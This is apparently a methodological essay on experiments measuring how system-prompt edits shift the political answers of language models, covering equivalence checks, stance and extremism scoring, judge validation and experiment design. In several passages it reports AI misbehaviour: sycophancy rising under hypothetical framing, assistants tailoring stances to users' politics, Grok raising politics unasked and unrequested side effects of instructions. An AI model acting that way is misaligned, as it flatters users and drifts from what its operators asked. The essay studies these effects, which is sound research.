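### A ladder of edits

It is useful to sort edits by how explicitly they call for different political answers. Every example in the table starts from the instruction not to take sides.

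| Rung | Example |
|---|---|
| Formatting | The same sentence as a bullet point, or without its full stop |
| Paraphrase | "On political issues where opinion is divided, remain impartial." |
| Change of tone | "Hey, please don't take sides on contested political questions, okay?" |
| General instruction added or removed | The sentence "Do not defer to the media" added after it |
| Named ideology or persona | "You are a committed libertarian" in its place |

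Deleting "not" removes only four characters, but it belongs on the fourth rung because it replaces one instruction with another. Changes of tone are the hardest to place. "Please try not to take sides" sounds more polite than the original but is also weaker, so a reader may reasonably conclude that taking sides is now tolerable. To test tone alone, an experimenter has to keep the instruction equally strong.

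The top rung covers two different kinds of persona. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes personas with an explicit ideology from those whose description contains no overt political label. "You are a committed libertarian" is plainly a request for libertarian answers. If the prompt is "You are a retired farmer", which describes a character, any political shift depends on what the model associates with retired farmers.

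A higher rung does not guarantee a larger effect. The LessWrong post *In other words* describes a five-day project in 2026 that tested 26 variations of users' prompts on 14 models. The project sorted the variations into tiers, from typos and formatting up to changes of sentiment and framing, and measured honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The researchers expected higher tiers to have larger effects but found no clear trend. Only presenting a request as hypothetical stood out, consistently increasing sycophancy. The project used just seven base prompts and four runs per variation, so it could easily have missed a moderate trend. Its results still suggest that the order of the rungs should describe the edits, and that their effects should be measured separately.

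### Where sensitivity ends and steerability begins

Both terms describe how much answers move, but a large movement is a defect in one case and often a success in the other. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList method for testing language software, makes the same distinction between invariance tests and directional tests. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not matter, such as a typo or a different place name, and expects the same output. In a directional test, the tester expects the output to change in a particular way. The tester has to decide what to expect before running the test, because the output alone cannot show which kind of test it was.

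Formatting changes and paraphrases of a system prompt call for invariance tests, while naming an ideology calls for a directional test. For edits between these, the right test depends on what the operator meant. Suppose a bank adds "Be direct" to its prompt because customers complain about long answers on fees. If the assistant then starts giving its opinion on abortion, the change shows sensitivity, because the bank didn't want it. A website for debating practice might add the same two words to get firm opinions, in which case the same change in answers would show steerability.

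Only the operator knows what an edit was intended to do, so they can always claim afterwards that an embarrassing shift was unintended. A researcher who works with the operator can ask for the intended change in writing before the first run. Outside researchers have to rely on what independent readers think the text requires. If these readers agree with each other but not with the operator, the instruction is badly written, and a shift that results from following it is hardly the model's fault.

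Confusing sensitivity with steerability can make studies look contradictory when they are not. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) replaced the system prompts of seven models with twelve ideological personas and kept the questionnaire the same. The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while differences between models accounted for less than 3%. An earlier audit by Sakhawat and colleagues kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire, and found that differences between models accounted for more than 90%. Bućan and colleagues point out that the two studies varied different things. Theirs measures steerability, and they concede that personas accounted for so much of the variation partly because they were chosen from across the whole political range.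 The earlier audit is closer to a test of sensitivity. A model can score low on sensitivity and high on steerability, which is probably what most operators want.

### Checking equivalence before collecting answers

Researchers can claim that a model is sensitive to small edits only if the versions of the prompt ask for the same thing. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, leave it to the researcher to decide which versions count as equivalent. Their own paraphrases vary vocabulary, formality and sentence structure but preserve the logic. For example, they change "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" to "I'm looking to purchase some new trainers". Even these two sentences differ slightly in meaning, since "trainers" suggests that the customer is British.

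Paraphrasing a political prompt can more easily change its meaning. Khetan and Khetan told a model to rewrite scenarios while preserving the context. In one scenario, a daughter who captains a sports team thinks a situation is unfair, and her parent has to choose between her athletic opportunity and her "social/moral standing". One paraphrase changes this standing to her "ethical and social reputation", and another to her "social and ethical integrity". Reputation is what other people think of her, while integrity is how she behaves, and a parent could well sacrifice her reputation for her sport but not her integrity. The original daughter is also "afraid to speak", while in both paraphrases she only hesitates. If a model answers these versions differently, it may be responding to these changes in meaning.

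Zhang and Guo could at least check their variants against a correct answer, but contested political questions don't have one. The alternative is to check the instructions in each version before anyone sees the model's answers, because knowing the results makes it tempting to find a difference in meaning wherever the answers differ.

The most direct way to test whether two versions of a system prompt are equivalent is to use blind raters. Each rater reads one complete version, without knowing that another exists, and writes down what the assistant must do, may do and must not do. The rater then answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the assistant may take a side on abortion, whether it may offend people and whether it should trust newspapers. The versions are equivalent if the raters of one give nearly the same answers to every question as the raters of the other.

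"Nearly the same" requires a threshold, and a tolerable gap fixed in advance, such as ten percentage points, is better than the absence of a statistically significant difference. Suppose 18 of 20 raters think the first version lets the assistant take sides and 14 of 20 think the second does. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four, so the difference is not significant, yet 20 points is a lot for two prompts that supposedly mean the same thing. With a ten-point limit, two versions count as equivalent only if the entire margin of error around the measured difference falls within that limit. If nine in ten raters say yes for each version, this takes about 50 raters per version, and more if the two groups differ slightly.

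Back-translation, a common check on multilingual questionnaires, can supplement the raters. One translator puts the prompt into another language, and a second, who has not seen the original, puts it back into English. This tends to reveal ambiguities because the first translator has to choose one reading. "Politically incorrect" might come back as "offensive" or as "unpopular", and an assistant could follow either meaning. The method is less good at catching connotations, which translators often leave out.

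Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets out formal conditions as part of a framework called "total evaluation error", which adapts the survey researchers' total survey error to language models. Two prompts count as variants of each other only if the following stay constant:

- the task, or the scoring instruction if the prompt is for a judge
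- the content inserted into the prompt, such as the question itself
- the answer format, for example a single letter or free text
- the reasoning level, meaning whether the model answers at once or works through steps first
- the scoring mode, for example a rating from 1 to 5 or a choice between two answers.

These conditions can decide the result of a study. In a test with multiple-choice exam questions, Messing excluded a variant that lacked one line about the answer format. The prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance, but would have accounted for 70% if the variant had been included. Without that line, the model probably gave answers that the scoring software could not read. Including the variant would have made the model seem extremely sensitive to phrasing, when the main problem was a missing formatting instruction.

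For system prompts, the conditions on the list are necessary but not sufficient. Adding the "politically incorrect" line to a prompt can leave the question, answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode unchanged, but people could still disagree about whether it changes the task. A study of political answers should therefore also require that both versions of the prompt permit and forbid the same things, and have blind raters check this.

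A paraphrase set can also be too uniform. Messing notes that paraphrases written by a model may resemble one another more than paraphrases written by different researchers would. If they do, the measured sensitivity will be too low. Including several versions written by people working independently would help.

### When a large effect is a fault

Even a short edit is not small in meaning if raters agree that it permits claims the old prompt ruled out. Many reactions to the Grok affair argue that the model is unreliable because a small edit had a large effect. That argument requires an edit that is small in meaning, and often the edit is small only in character count.

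The second premise requires a comparison, because almost any edit may move the answers a little. An effect is large only if it clearly exceeds the shifts produced by repeated runs and by a placebo edit. *In other words* compared rewritten prompts with repeated runs of the original. For sycophancy, rewriting the prompt changed the scores of nearly all models by more than repeating it did, but this was less clear for honesty and persuasion. Bućan and colleagues made a version of the placebo comparison, using a neutral system prompt as long as their personas, and found that length did not explain the shifts.

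The argument also relies on the unstated premise that a reliable model responds to a small edit with a small change. This is true for paraphrases but not for instructions in general. In the example of the deleted "not", an assistant that took sides only slightly more often after the edit would be ignoring its operator.

The most serious objection to treating every large effect as a defect is that developers build assistants to obey short but meaningful instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that the company wants its models to follow applicable instructions even when some people would object to the outcome, because otherwise it would have to decide moral questions for everyone. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to measurement. If a model writes a one-sided text because a user requested it, the text mostly shows compliance and is little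 evidence of the model's own stance.

The objection holds when the operator asked for the shift. If an operator tells an assistant to defend low taxes and it does, critics who dislike the result should complain to the operator. But obedience does not justify shifts on other subjects that nobody asked for, as when the same instruction also makes the assistant more hostile to immigrants.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, show how to separate the two kinds of error. They asked models to rewrite texts, for example to make them more formal, and measured formality, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary and length. These four measurements place each text at a point in a four-dimensional space, and the request is an arrow from the original text to the desired point. Miscalibration is going too far or not far enough along the arrow, and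 a side effect is movement at right angles to it. The side-effect score is the sideways movement divided by the total movement, so 0 means no side effects and 1 means that the text changed only in ways nobody requested.

The best model in their main comparison, Llama 3.3, had a median of 0.718, which means a text moves slightly further sideways than along the arrow. Rewording the request, even to tell the model not to change anything else, did not solve the problem. Chang and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier and did not study politics, but the same calculation works with subjects in place of properties of a text. If an instruction about taxes moves answers on taxes and on immigration by half a point each, the measure is 0.71. Research on training has found even broader effects. According to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour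 can lead to bad answers outside that area.

What counts as another subject is debatable because political opinions are correlated. People who want lower taxes often also want less regulation, and a model trained on their writing will have learned the connection. It seems better to accept a shift on another question only if the instruction gives a reason to answer that question differently. Accepting any shift that matches correlations among voters would also excuse the hostility to immigrants if the two opinions happened to go together in the training data. Blind raters can apply the stricter standard by marking, before the first run, which questions an instruction bears on. A named ideology bears on nearly all political questions, so a broad shift is acceptable in that case. An instruction to distrust the media is harder to judge because it concerns every subject on which newspapers are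 a source, but gives no reason to move all answers in one political direction.

To detect this kind of fault, a study has to include questions that the edit should not affect. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that their audit, which asked only political questions, could not detect side effects outside its political scales. A test of an instruction about the media would need questions on unrelated topics, such as arithmetic or cooking, and political questions that the raters had marked as unaffected.

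## What counts as a political or an extremist answer

Once raters agree which questions an edit should affect, the experimenter has to decide what to record about each answer. A single left-right score is rarely enough, because an answer can change in at least four ways: whether it takes a position (engagement), which side it takes (stance), which facts, sources and words it uses (slant), and whether it is extremist.

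### Four outcomes

Suppose users ask an assistant whether their city should cap rents, and it lists arguments for both sides without choosing one. A system prompt edit that tells it to be more forthcoming could make it take a position in half of its runs, for the cap as often as against it. Its engagement would rise, but its answers overall would not favor either side. Another edit could make it cite mostly studies from landlords' associations while still taking no position. This would change its slant, but a judge who looks only for a declared position would miss it.

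Suppose the assistant already opposes the rent cap. If an edit to the system prompt makes it support the cap, its stance has changed. If the edit instead makes it add that tenants who campaign for a cap should lose the right to vote, its stance on rents is the same, but the answer is now arguably extremist.

Slant is the hardest of the four to measure, partly because it depends on more than the model. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* scores open-ended answers on several kinds of bias but excludes web search, because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. An instruction to treat the media as biased, like the one xAI gave Grok, could well have much of its effect by changing which sources are selected.

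### When an edit changes who gets an answer

Averaging stance only over answers that take a position can mislead when an edit changes how often the assistant takes one. Suppose an assistant takes a side on immigration in 40 of 100 conversations and scores −1 (moderately left) each time. After an edit, it takes a side in 80 of 100. The original 40 still score −1, and the 40 new ones score +1. The average rises from −1 to 0, even though the assistant's stance has not changed in any conversation where it already took a side. Scoring refusals as 0 does not help much, because the average still rises, from −0.4 to 0, and this method treats refusals, which have no stance, as moderate opinions.

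The experimenter cannot see which of the 80 conversations the assistant would also have answered under the old prompt. The economist David Lee published a method in 2009 that bounds the change for those conversations. It removes the surplus share of the larger group, here half of the 80 answers, first from the top of the scale and then from the bottom. The remaining answers average −1 in the first case and +1 in the second, so the true change lies between 0 and 2 points. Because this range includes 0, the data do not establish any change of stance.

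Lee's method assumes that the edit only adds answers or only removes them. An edit that makes an assistant more open with some users and more guarded with others breaks this assumption. Worst-case bounds don't need the assumption because they give every refusal the most extreme possible score. In the example, they run from −1.2 to +2, a range that is safe but not very informative.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, September 2026) reports on 7,500 scripted conversations with models from six developers. In most of them, the user first revealed a randomly assigned view over seven messages, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless control, pineapple on pizza. Timoneda describes the systems as deployed but accessed them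 through APIs or ran them locally, so the results may not hold for consumer products.

Two judge models first sorted the answers into three categories by how they engaged with the question. An answer counted as taking a position if the assistant presented a view as its own, even a balanced one such as "both sides have real merit". If it only described other people's views, it counted as a refusal. The third category was for answers that state one side as plain fact, as assistants usually do on climate change. The judges then scored all answers except refusals on a scale from 0 to 10.

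On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time, while the other five refused 76% to 100% of the time. Google's Gemma refused all 900 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, but in 5% or less of its answers to anyone else. Scoring refusals as 5 makes both Gemma and Claude look centrist, although Claude treats users differently according to their politics.

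The bounds also distinguish cases that would look alike in a simple average. GPT's answers to strongly liberal users were between 3.5 and 3.7 points more favourable to legal abortion than its answers to strongly conservative users, so it clearly adapted its stance. For Claude, the same difference is between −0.4 and 4.6 points. The audit therefore shows that Claude's engagement depended on the user, but it doesn't show that its stance did.

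Every model adapted to the user's taste in pizza. This shows that the models can follow a user's opinion, but it does not establish Timoneda's suggestion that their restraint on abortion was chosen deliberately. Every model condemned the Nazi regime, even when the user thought history had judged it too harshly. Answers can therefore differ greatly in stance and engagement on one subject while none are extremist on another.

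A refusal can also come too late to keep a conversation neutral. DeepSeek's model declined about three quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but its replies to the user's last remark before the question already averaged a score of 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones. Scoring only the final answers would have missed this difference.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

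Timoneda had collected the same abortion conversations from Grok 3 in February 2026 and could compare them with those from Grok 4.3 in July. The stance scale runs from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and each row is based on 150 answers per version.

| User's view | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: mean stance | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: mean stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
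| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | – | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

With refusals scored at 5, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72, so the two versions seem to differ little. But among answers that take a position, the average falls from about 5.7 to 3.6. Roughly half of that fall occurs because Grok 4.3 takes a position with conservative users much more often. The rest comes from changes in what it tells users, especially strongly liberal users, whom Grok 3 agreed with but Grok 4.3 did not.

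Timoneda concludes that the newer version leans more conservative. This is true overall, but moderately conservative users received answers more favourable to legal abortion than before. The figure for strongly conservative users under Grok 3 is based on two answers, and a single judge scored both versions. The comparison also does not measure the effect of system prompts, because the model had changed. An experiment on a system prompt edit could use the same table to compare the two prompts instead of the two versions.

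### Questionnaires, paired requests and writing tasks

The way a study elicits answers determines which of the four outcomes it can detect. The oldest method is to give the model a political questionnaire and let it choose "agree" or "disagree". This takes little effort and allows comparison with human respondents. But a ticked box has no slant to measure, and the format hides changes in engagement because the model cannot decline to answer. Researchers also dispute whether forced choices reveal a position. Agreement bias is a further problem if most of the statements lean the same way.

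Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares how a model treats requests from opposite political sides. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as requests for help arguing for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. A judge model checks whether both responses are equally helpful and well argued, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refuses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

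The ranking partly reflects differences in system prompts. Anthropic ran its own models, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the result.

Paired requests are good at detecting unequal help, but most of them name a side, so they are less useful for detecting what an assistant writes when nobody has asked for one. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one when a request names neither.

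Writing tasks that don't request a side fill this gap. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) took 3,916 request templates ("write a blog about ...") and 212 political issues from real conversations with chatbots and combined them into 2.49 million prompts. A judge labels each text a model writes as only for, mostly for, neutral, mostly against or only against the issue, or as a refusal. For each of the eight models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, at least 70% of the issues had a single label that applied to at least half of the model's texts on that issue. GPT-4o-mini's texts were consistently positive or negative on 111 of the 212 issues.

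*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method for the Swedish election of September 2026. It combined 107 propositions, most of them from questionnaires that match voters with parties, with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, positive and negative). Six models produced about 148,000 texts. On neutral prompts, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 propositions, while Grok 4.3 wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of 50 of them. No model wrote mostly against any proposition.

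The last result looks like agreement bias, and the prompts may have caused it. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already requests arguments in favour. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals are politically opposed. Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92, taking the conservative side both times. Since all six models received the same prompts, the difference between Grok and the others is better evidence of political leaning than the support for either proposal. Grok also stood out on migration and crime.

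All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties within a model remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The measure also mixes engagement with stance, because the party positions run from −2 to +2 without a 0, so a model that writes balanced texts will be closest to the party with the mildest positions.

Writing tasks can also miss differences in slant. Two texts can receive the same label because both entirely favour harsher sentences, even if one argues from concern for victims and the other from public order. The Swedish study also made each request only once, with no earlier conversation. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma names the user's history as a next topic to examine.

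The choice of method can reverse how balanced a model appears. GPT wrote the most balanced texts in the Swedish study but was the most likely to take sides in Timoneda's audit, where users asked directly and insisted. The GPT versions may have differed, but the pressure from users probably mattered too. Khetan and Khetan found that commitment to a position rose from 3.1 to 4.5 on a five-point scale when they replaced direct questions with role-play that forced a decision. Studies also label answers differently. Bruinsma and colleagues counted fewer than 1% of texts as refusals, partly because their scale classes a text that only presents both sides as "neutral", while Timoneda's classes it as a refusal. An experimenter who expects an edit to affect several outcomes should therefore use more than one method, with the same labels throughout.

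### Three definitions of extremism

Extremism needs its own label and definition because a left-right scale doesn't show where it begins. Someone who wants to abolish income tax is far to the right on economics, and someone who wants to nationalise every bank is far to the left, but both can accept elections and equal rights. An antisemitic answer can also come with moderate views on taxes. Averages are a poor way to find extremist answers too, because such answers are normally rare. If one answer in 1,000 moves from 0 to +2, the mean moves by only 0.002.

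Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, compare three definitions, slightly adapted:

- The UK government defines extremism as promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance. The ideology must aim to destroy the rights of others, to undermine or replace liberal democracy, or to intentionally create a permissive environment for either.
- The researcher J. M. Berger defines it as the belief that the success or survival of one's own group can never be separated from hostile action against another group. Hostile action ranges from verbal attacks to genocide.
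- The terrorism scholar Alex Schmid describes political expression that the moderate mainstream rejects, with typical traits such as being anti-democratic, intolerant and willing to use any means.

Three invented answers show where the definitions disagree. The first says that a nation can survive only as long as it keeps ridiculing its immigrants. This fits Berger's definition but may not fit the UK one, because it is unclear whether anyone would lose their rights, and it has few of Schmid's traits. The second recommends replacing parliament with a permanent council of engineers. It is neither left nor right and expresses no hostility to anyone. It is anti-democratic in Schmid's sense, but it lacks the hostile action in Berger's definition and the hatred, violence or intolerance that the UK definition requires. The third endorses nothing but presents a violent movement's programme as one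 respectable option among several. Only the UK definition covers this directly, and only if it is done intentionally. An assistant's intentions are unclear at best, so a judge needs a rule about the text itself, such as one based on whether it omits the movement's violence.

Nikolaev and Mattheis had models search 200,000 documents from Dolma, a public collection of training text, for extremist content. Gemma 4 flagged 301 documents under Berger's definition, 205 under Schmid's and 195 under the UK one. About half of the 301 were also flagged under Schmid's definition. The choice of model made a bigger difference than the choice of definition, as Llama 3 flagged 1,356 documents under Berger's.

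Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 documents that Gemma had flagged and a second model had confirmed. Only ten were extremist. These were five of the ten found with the UK definition, three of Schmid's ten and two of Berger's ten. Six others were hate speech without an extremist narrative, and four were news articles about extremists or terrorism. The sample is too small to rank the definitions. Assistants often have to explain what extremists believe, and a scorer could mistake those explanations for extremism, as happened with the news articles. A scoring instruction should therefore separate describing a view from promoting it, and hate speech probably deserves its own label.

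### Checking the judges

Researchers usually check a judge first by comparing its labels with people's. For IssueBench, two researchers independently labelled 500 answers and disagreed on only 14. Röttger and colleagues then tried 13 models with eight scoring instructions and kept the combination closest to the human labels. Its F1 score, which summarises accuracy over the six labels and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77, or 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as the same. The chosen judge almost never confused support with opposition. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers used the same 500 answers to choose the judge and to measure its accuracy.

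Human labels for checking the judges have to come from material like the study's own. Timoneda hand-scored 700 answers, all from an earlier GPT model that never argued for restricting abortion, so this is a weak test of how the judges handle conservative answers. Based on the judges' labels, 555 of the 700 were excluded as refusals or disputed cases, but Timoneda had given 208 of these a 6 or a 7, slightly on the side of legal abortion. The refusal label may have hidden some slant, or Timoneda may have scored a little high. Bruinsma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to code Swedish texts and had not yet finished comparing it with human coders.

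Several judge models from different developers are a useful second check, especially when a judge also scores its own developer's assistant. Timoneda recalculated the results with each judge alone, and the main findings held. But agreement does not prove that the judges are right. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, whereas human raters agreed on 85%. Models may be more consistent than people because they share mistakes. Disagreements can be more informative than agreement. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two judges differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response politely failed to do what the user had asked, but Claude did not accept such pairs.

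Judges should also be blind to which system prompt produced an answer. Otherwise a judge that has read "be politically incorrect" may find offence where there is none. In the Swedish study the judge saw the full request, including whether it asked for a positive or a negative text, which may have inflated the models' apparent compliance rate.

Too much blinding also causes errors. Timoneda's judges saw only the answer, so they knew neither the user's politics nor the question. When users insisted on a straight answer to whether Nazism was evil, most models replied "Yes". One judge often scored this single word 5 and the other 0, on a scale where 10 is full condemnation. Gemma and Grok therefore appeared to soften under pressure until Timoneda rescored the short answers in context. The best arrangement is to show the judge the question and the answer but hide the system prompt.

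Finally, a judge model can have a political slant. Khetan and Khetan tested this with three control answers, one left-wing, one right-wing and one balanced, on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Their three judge models gave the left-wing answer 50.1 on average, the right-wing one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. They used only one balanced answer, and it may itself have leaned left. If it did not, the judges' offset of 15.5 points matters a good deal for claims about a model's absolute position, because several of the models tested scored only between 25 and 30.

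Comparing two prompts cancels out a constant error in the judge's scores, but the comparison can still mislead if the judge places equally partisan left-wing and right-wing answers at different distances from a balanced one. The right-wing control was 78 points from the balanced control, and the left-wing control was only 35. If the two controls were equally partisan, an edit that moved half of the answers to the left and half equally far to the right would look like a shift to the right. An experimenter can check for this problem by giving the judge pairs of answers that are identical except that the two parties have changed places.

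## Designing a split-ballot experiment on system prompts

A researcher testing system prompts randomly assigns requests to versions of the prompt, much as a pollster randomly assigns people to versions of a question. A request is the model's entire input for one answer (the system prompt, any earlier conversation and the question), and each request produces one run.

Models are easier to experiment on than people in one way: a model reached through an API retains nothing between requests. Pew Research Center had to put its two wordings to different people, because someone who has just said that plenty of jobs are available will remember this when asked about good jobs. With a model, the experimenter can ask the same question under every arm and repeat it as often as the budget allows. Repeated runs show the spread of answers under each prompt, so the experimenter can detect an edit that pushes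 some runs left and others right, even if the average doesn't change.

The sample of questions is harder to defend, because researchers usually pick political questions by hand, while pollsters draw respondents at random from a population. Ten thousand runs of one question about abortion give a precise result for that question but don't show how the system prompt affects answers about taxes.

### The average effect of an edit

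An edit turns version A of a prompt into version B. For one question, in one context and with one phrasing of the edit, the effect is the mean score under B minus the mean score under A. The average effect is the mean of these differences over all the questions, contexts and phrasings in the study:

average effect = mean over all combinations of (mean score under B − mean score under A)

The score can be any outcome that every answer has, such as 1 if it takes a side and 0 if it doesn't. Estimating an edit's effect on stance requires bounds like Lee's, because the edit can change which answers have a stance.

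The average effect depends on which combinations are included and how they are weighted. Suppose an instruction raises the share of extremist answers by 0.1 percentage points under neutral posts and by 0.9 under hostile ones. With equal weights, the average effect is 0.5 points. If one real request in 100 comes from a hostile thread, the average for actual users is about 0.11 points. An operator who wants to know how many bad answers to expect needs the second average. Finding the conditions in which the instruction is dangerous requires looking at the two contexts separately.

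### Four versions of one prompt

After the Grok posts of July 2025, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns the fact-checking site PolitiFact, told the site that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. To test this for a "politically incorrect" instruction, an experimenter needs four versions of the same prompt:

| Arm | Sentence added, always in the same place |
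|---|---|
| Original | None |
| Line | "You may make politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated." |
| Placebo | "You may use common technical abbreviations if they are widely understood." |
| Mirrored line | "You may make politically correct claims if they are well substantiated." |

The three added sentences have eleven words each and the same grammar. The placebo is also an instruction, but some studies use one that isn't. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) studied whether instructions about the format of an answer affect how easily a model gives in when a user disputes the answer. Its control was a remark of equal length that asked for nothing: "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening."

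Such a remark suits a chat but would look odd in a system prompt, which consists mostly of instructions. The line being tested would also differ from it in two ways, by having political content and by giving the model one more thing to do. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable control. It compares a reminder meant to stop models from seeing correlations where there are none with a reminder of about the same length that mainly asks for a clear, properly formatted answer. Both reminders changed features inside the model that are linked to structure and instructions, but only the first substantially strengthened those linked to analytical and causal reasoning.

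The placebo also has to sit in the same position as the line it controls for, so a placebo at the end of a prompt is a poor control for a line in the middle. When Gupta and colleagues moved a format instruction from the user's objection to the original question, one small model gave in to the objection 19.0 percentage points more often and another 7.8 points less often, on the same 36 questions. The instruction's wording also changed slightly, and the 7.8-point drop could be chance, but the difference between the two models was statistically significant.

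The mirrored line tests whether the direction of the instruction matters. The mirror is imperfect because most assistants already make politically correct claims, so permission to make them adds little. Blind raters should therefore check all four versions first. An experimenter who is more interested in how strong the instruction has to be can instead use a softer line, such as one that lets the assistant "mention" politically incorrect claims but not "make" them.

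Macmillan-Scott and colleagues mirrored the questions themselves, using pairs such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and took a neutral baseline from national election surveys. Comparing the matched versions with each other is cleaner than comparing either with the baseline, because the survey questions can differ from the matched versions in more than the contested terms.

The experimenter should write several phrasings of the line, say five, because a result from only one sentence per arm could depend on its exact wording. Each phrasing should have its own placebo and mirrored version, with the same length and grammar.

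### Questions and contexts

Every arm gets the same questions. A reasonable list might contain 40 political questions and 20 non-political ones, such as arithmetic and recipes. Writing the political questions in more than one way helps, because the way they are written can affect the answers. *Templated or fully synthetic?* found that GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 both gave answers further from neutral when the questions were built from templates than when a model wrote them.

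The non-political questions test for spillover. A left-right score doesn't apply to a recipe, so the judge records whether the answer is correct, how long it is and whether it brings up politics unasked, as Grok did with South Africa in May 2025. Models do carry instructions over to matters they should not affect. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of models that simulate users, paired attitudes to risk with colour preferences. Changing one shifted choices about the other by more than 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, in all 20 texts and for all six models.

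Spillover can also occur between political subjects. Timoneda added a question about gun control to the conversations about abortion, and Grok was the only assistant whose answers on guns mirrored the user's view on abortion. The political list should therefore include some questions that raters have marked as unaffected by the line.

The experimenter then places each question in two contexts, a neutral thread and a charged one of the same length. According to xAI, the prompt lines it blamed in July 2025 caused harm partly through what users had already written in a thread, so a study without threads could have found them harmless. The charged threads should come from more than one political direction, because otherwise an assistant that only copies a thread's tone will appear to favour whichever side the threads came from.

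The experiment takes 12,000 requests with 60 questions, two contexts, five phrasings, four arms and five runs of each combination. The original prompt has no added sentence to rephrase, so the experimenter repeats it unchanged until it has as many runs as each of the other arms. Measuring rare extremist answers requires many more runs.

### Running the experiment

For each combination of question, context and phrasing, the experimenter sends all four arms in random order before moving on to the next combination. Random assignment balances respondents' traits in a poll, but here it mainly balances when each arm runs. This matters because a model's answers can change over time even if nobody edits the prompt.

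Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score followed daily and weekly rhythms, whose highest and lowest points were about 14% of the scale apart. These rhythms explained a fifth of the variation in the ten-answer averages, and so much less of the variation between single answers. GPT-4o is an old model, and the finding may not carry over to political questions, but anyone who runs one arm in the morning and another at night risks mistaking such a rhythm for an effect of the prompt edit.

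Providers also change their services without notice. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked the consumer versions of several chatbots to score 40 decisions by American presidents, twice a day for 30 days. Three changes in the services shifted the scores with little or no sign in the interface. On six days Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual, and its scores changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores on five days in the week before its successor was released. If its operator had announced a new system prompt on the first of those five days, most observers would have attributed the change to the prompt.

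However, not every difference between days is drift. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports a test in which a judge model repeated 100 ranking tasks after 24 hours and reproduced only 78 of the rankings. A follow-up found almost the same agreement between repeats on one day (0.805) as between repeats on different days (0.800), which suggests that the mismatches came from ordinary variation between runs rather than an overnight change. It is hard to know in advance which kind of variation a study will face, but interleaving the arms takes almost no extra effort and protects against both.

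Each question also needs its own conversation. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of giving a model a questionnaire: all questions in one request, one question after another in the same conversation, and a new conversation for each question. The choice affected how well the simulated answers matched those of American survey respondents. The paper recommends a single request as the default for simulating surveys because it saves a lot of computing time. In an experiment on prompts, however, when questions share a conversation, an edit can change the tenth answer both directly and through the nine before it. In Vasilyev's data, scores differed more between consecutive days than within a day, most likely because the 40 decisions appeared in a new order each day.

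Multiple-choice questions need their options in random order. Kreutner and colleagues report that the small model Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first.

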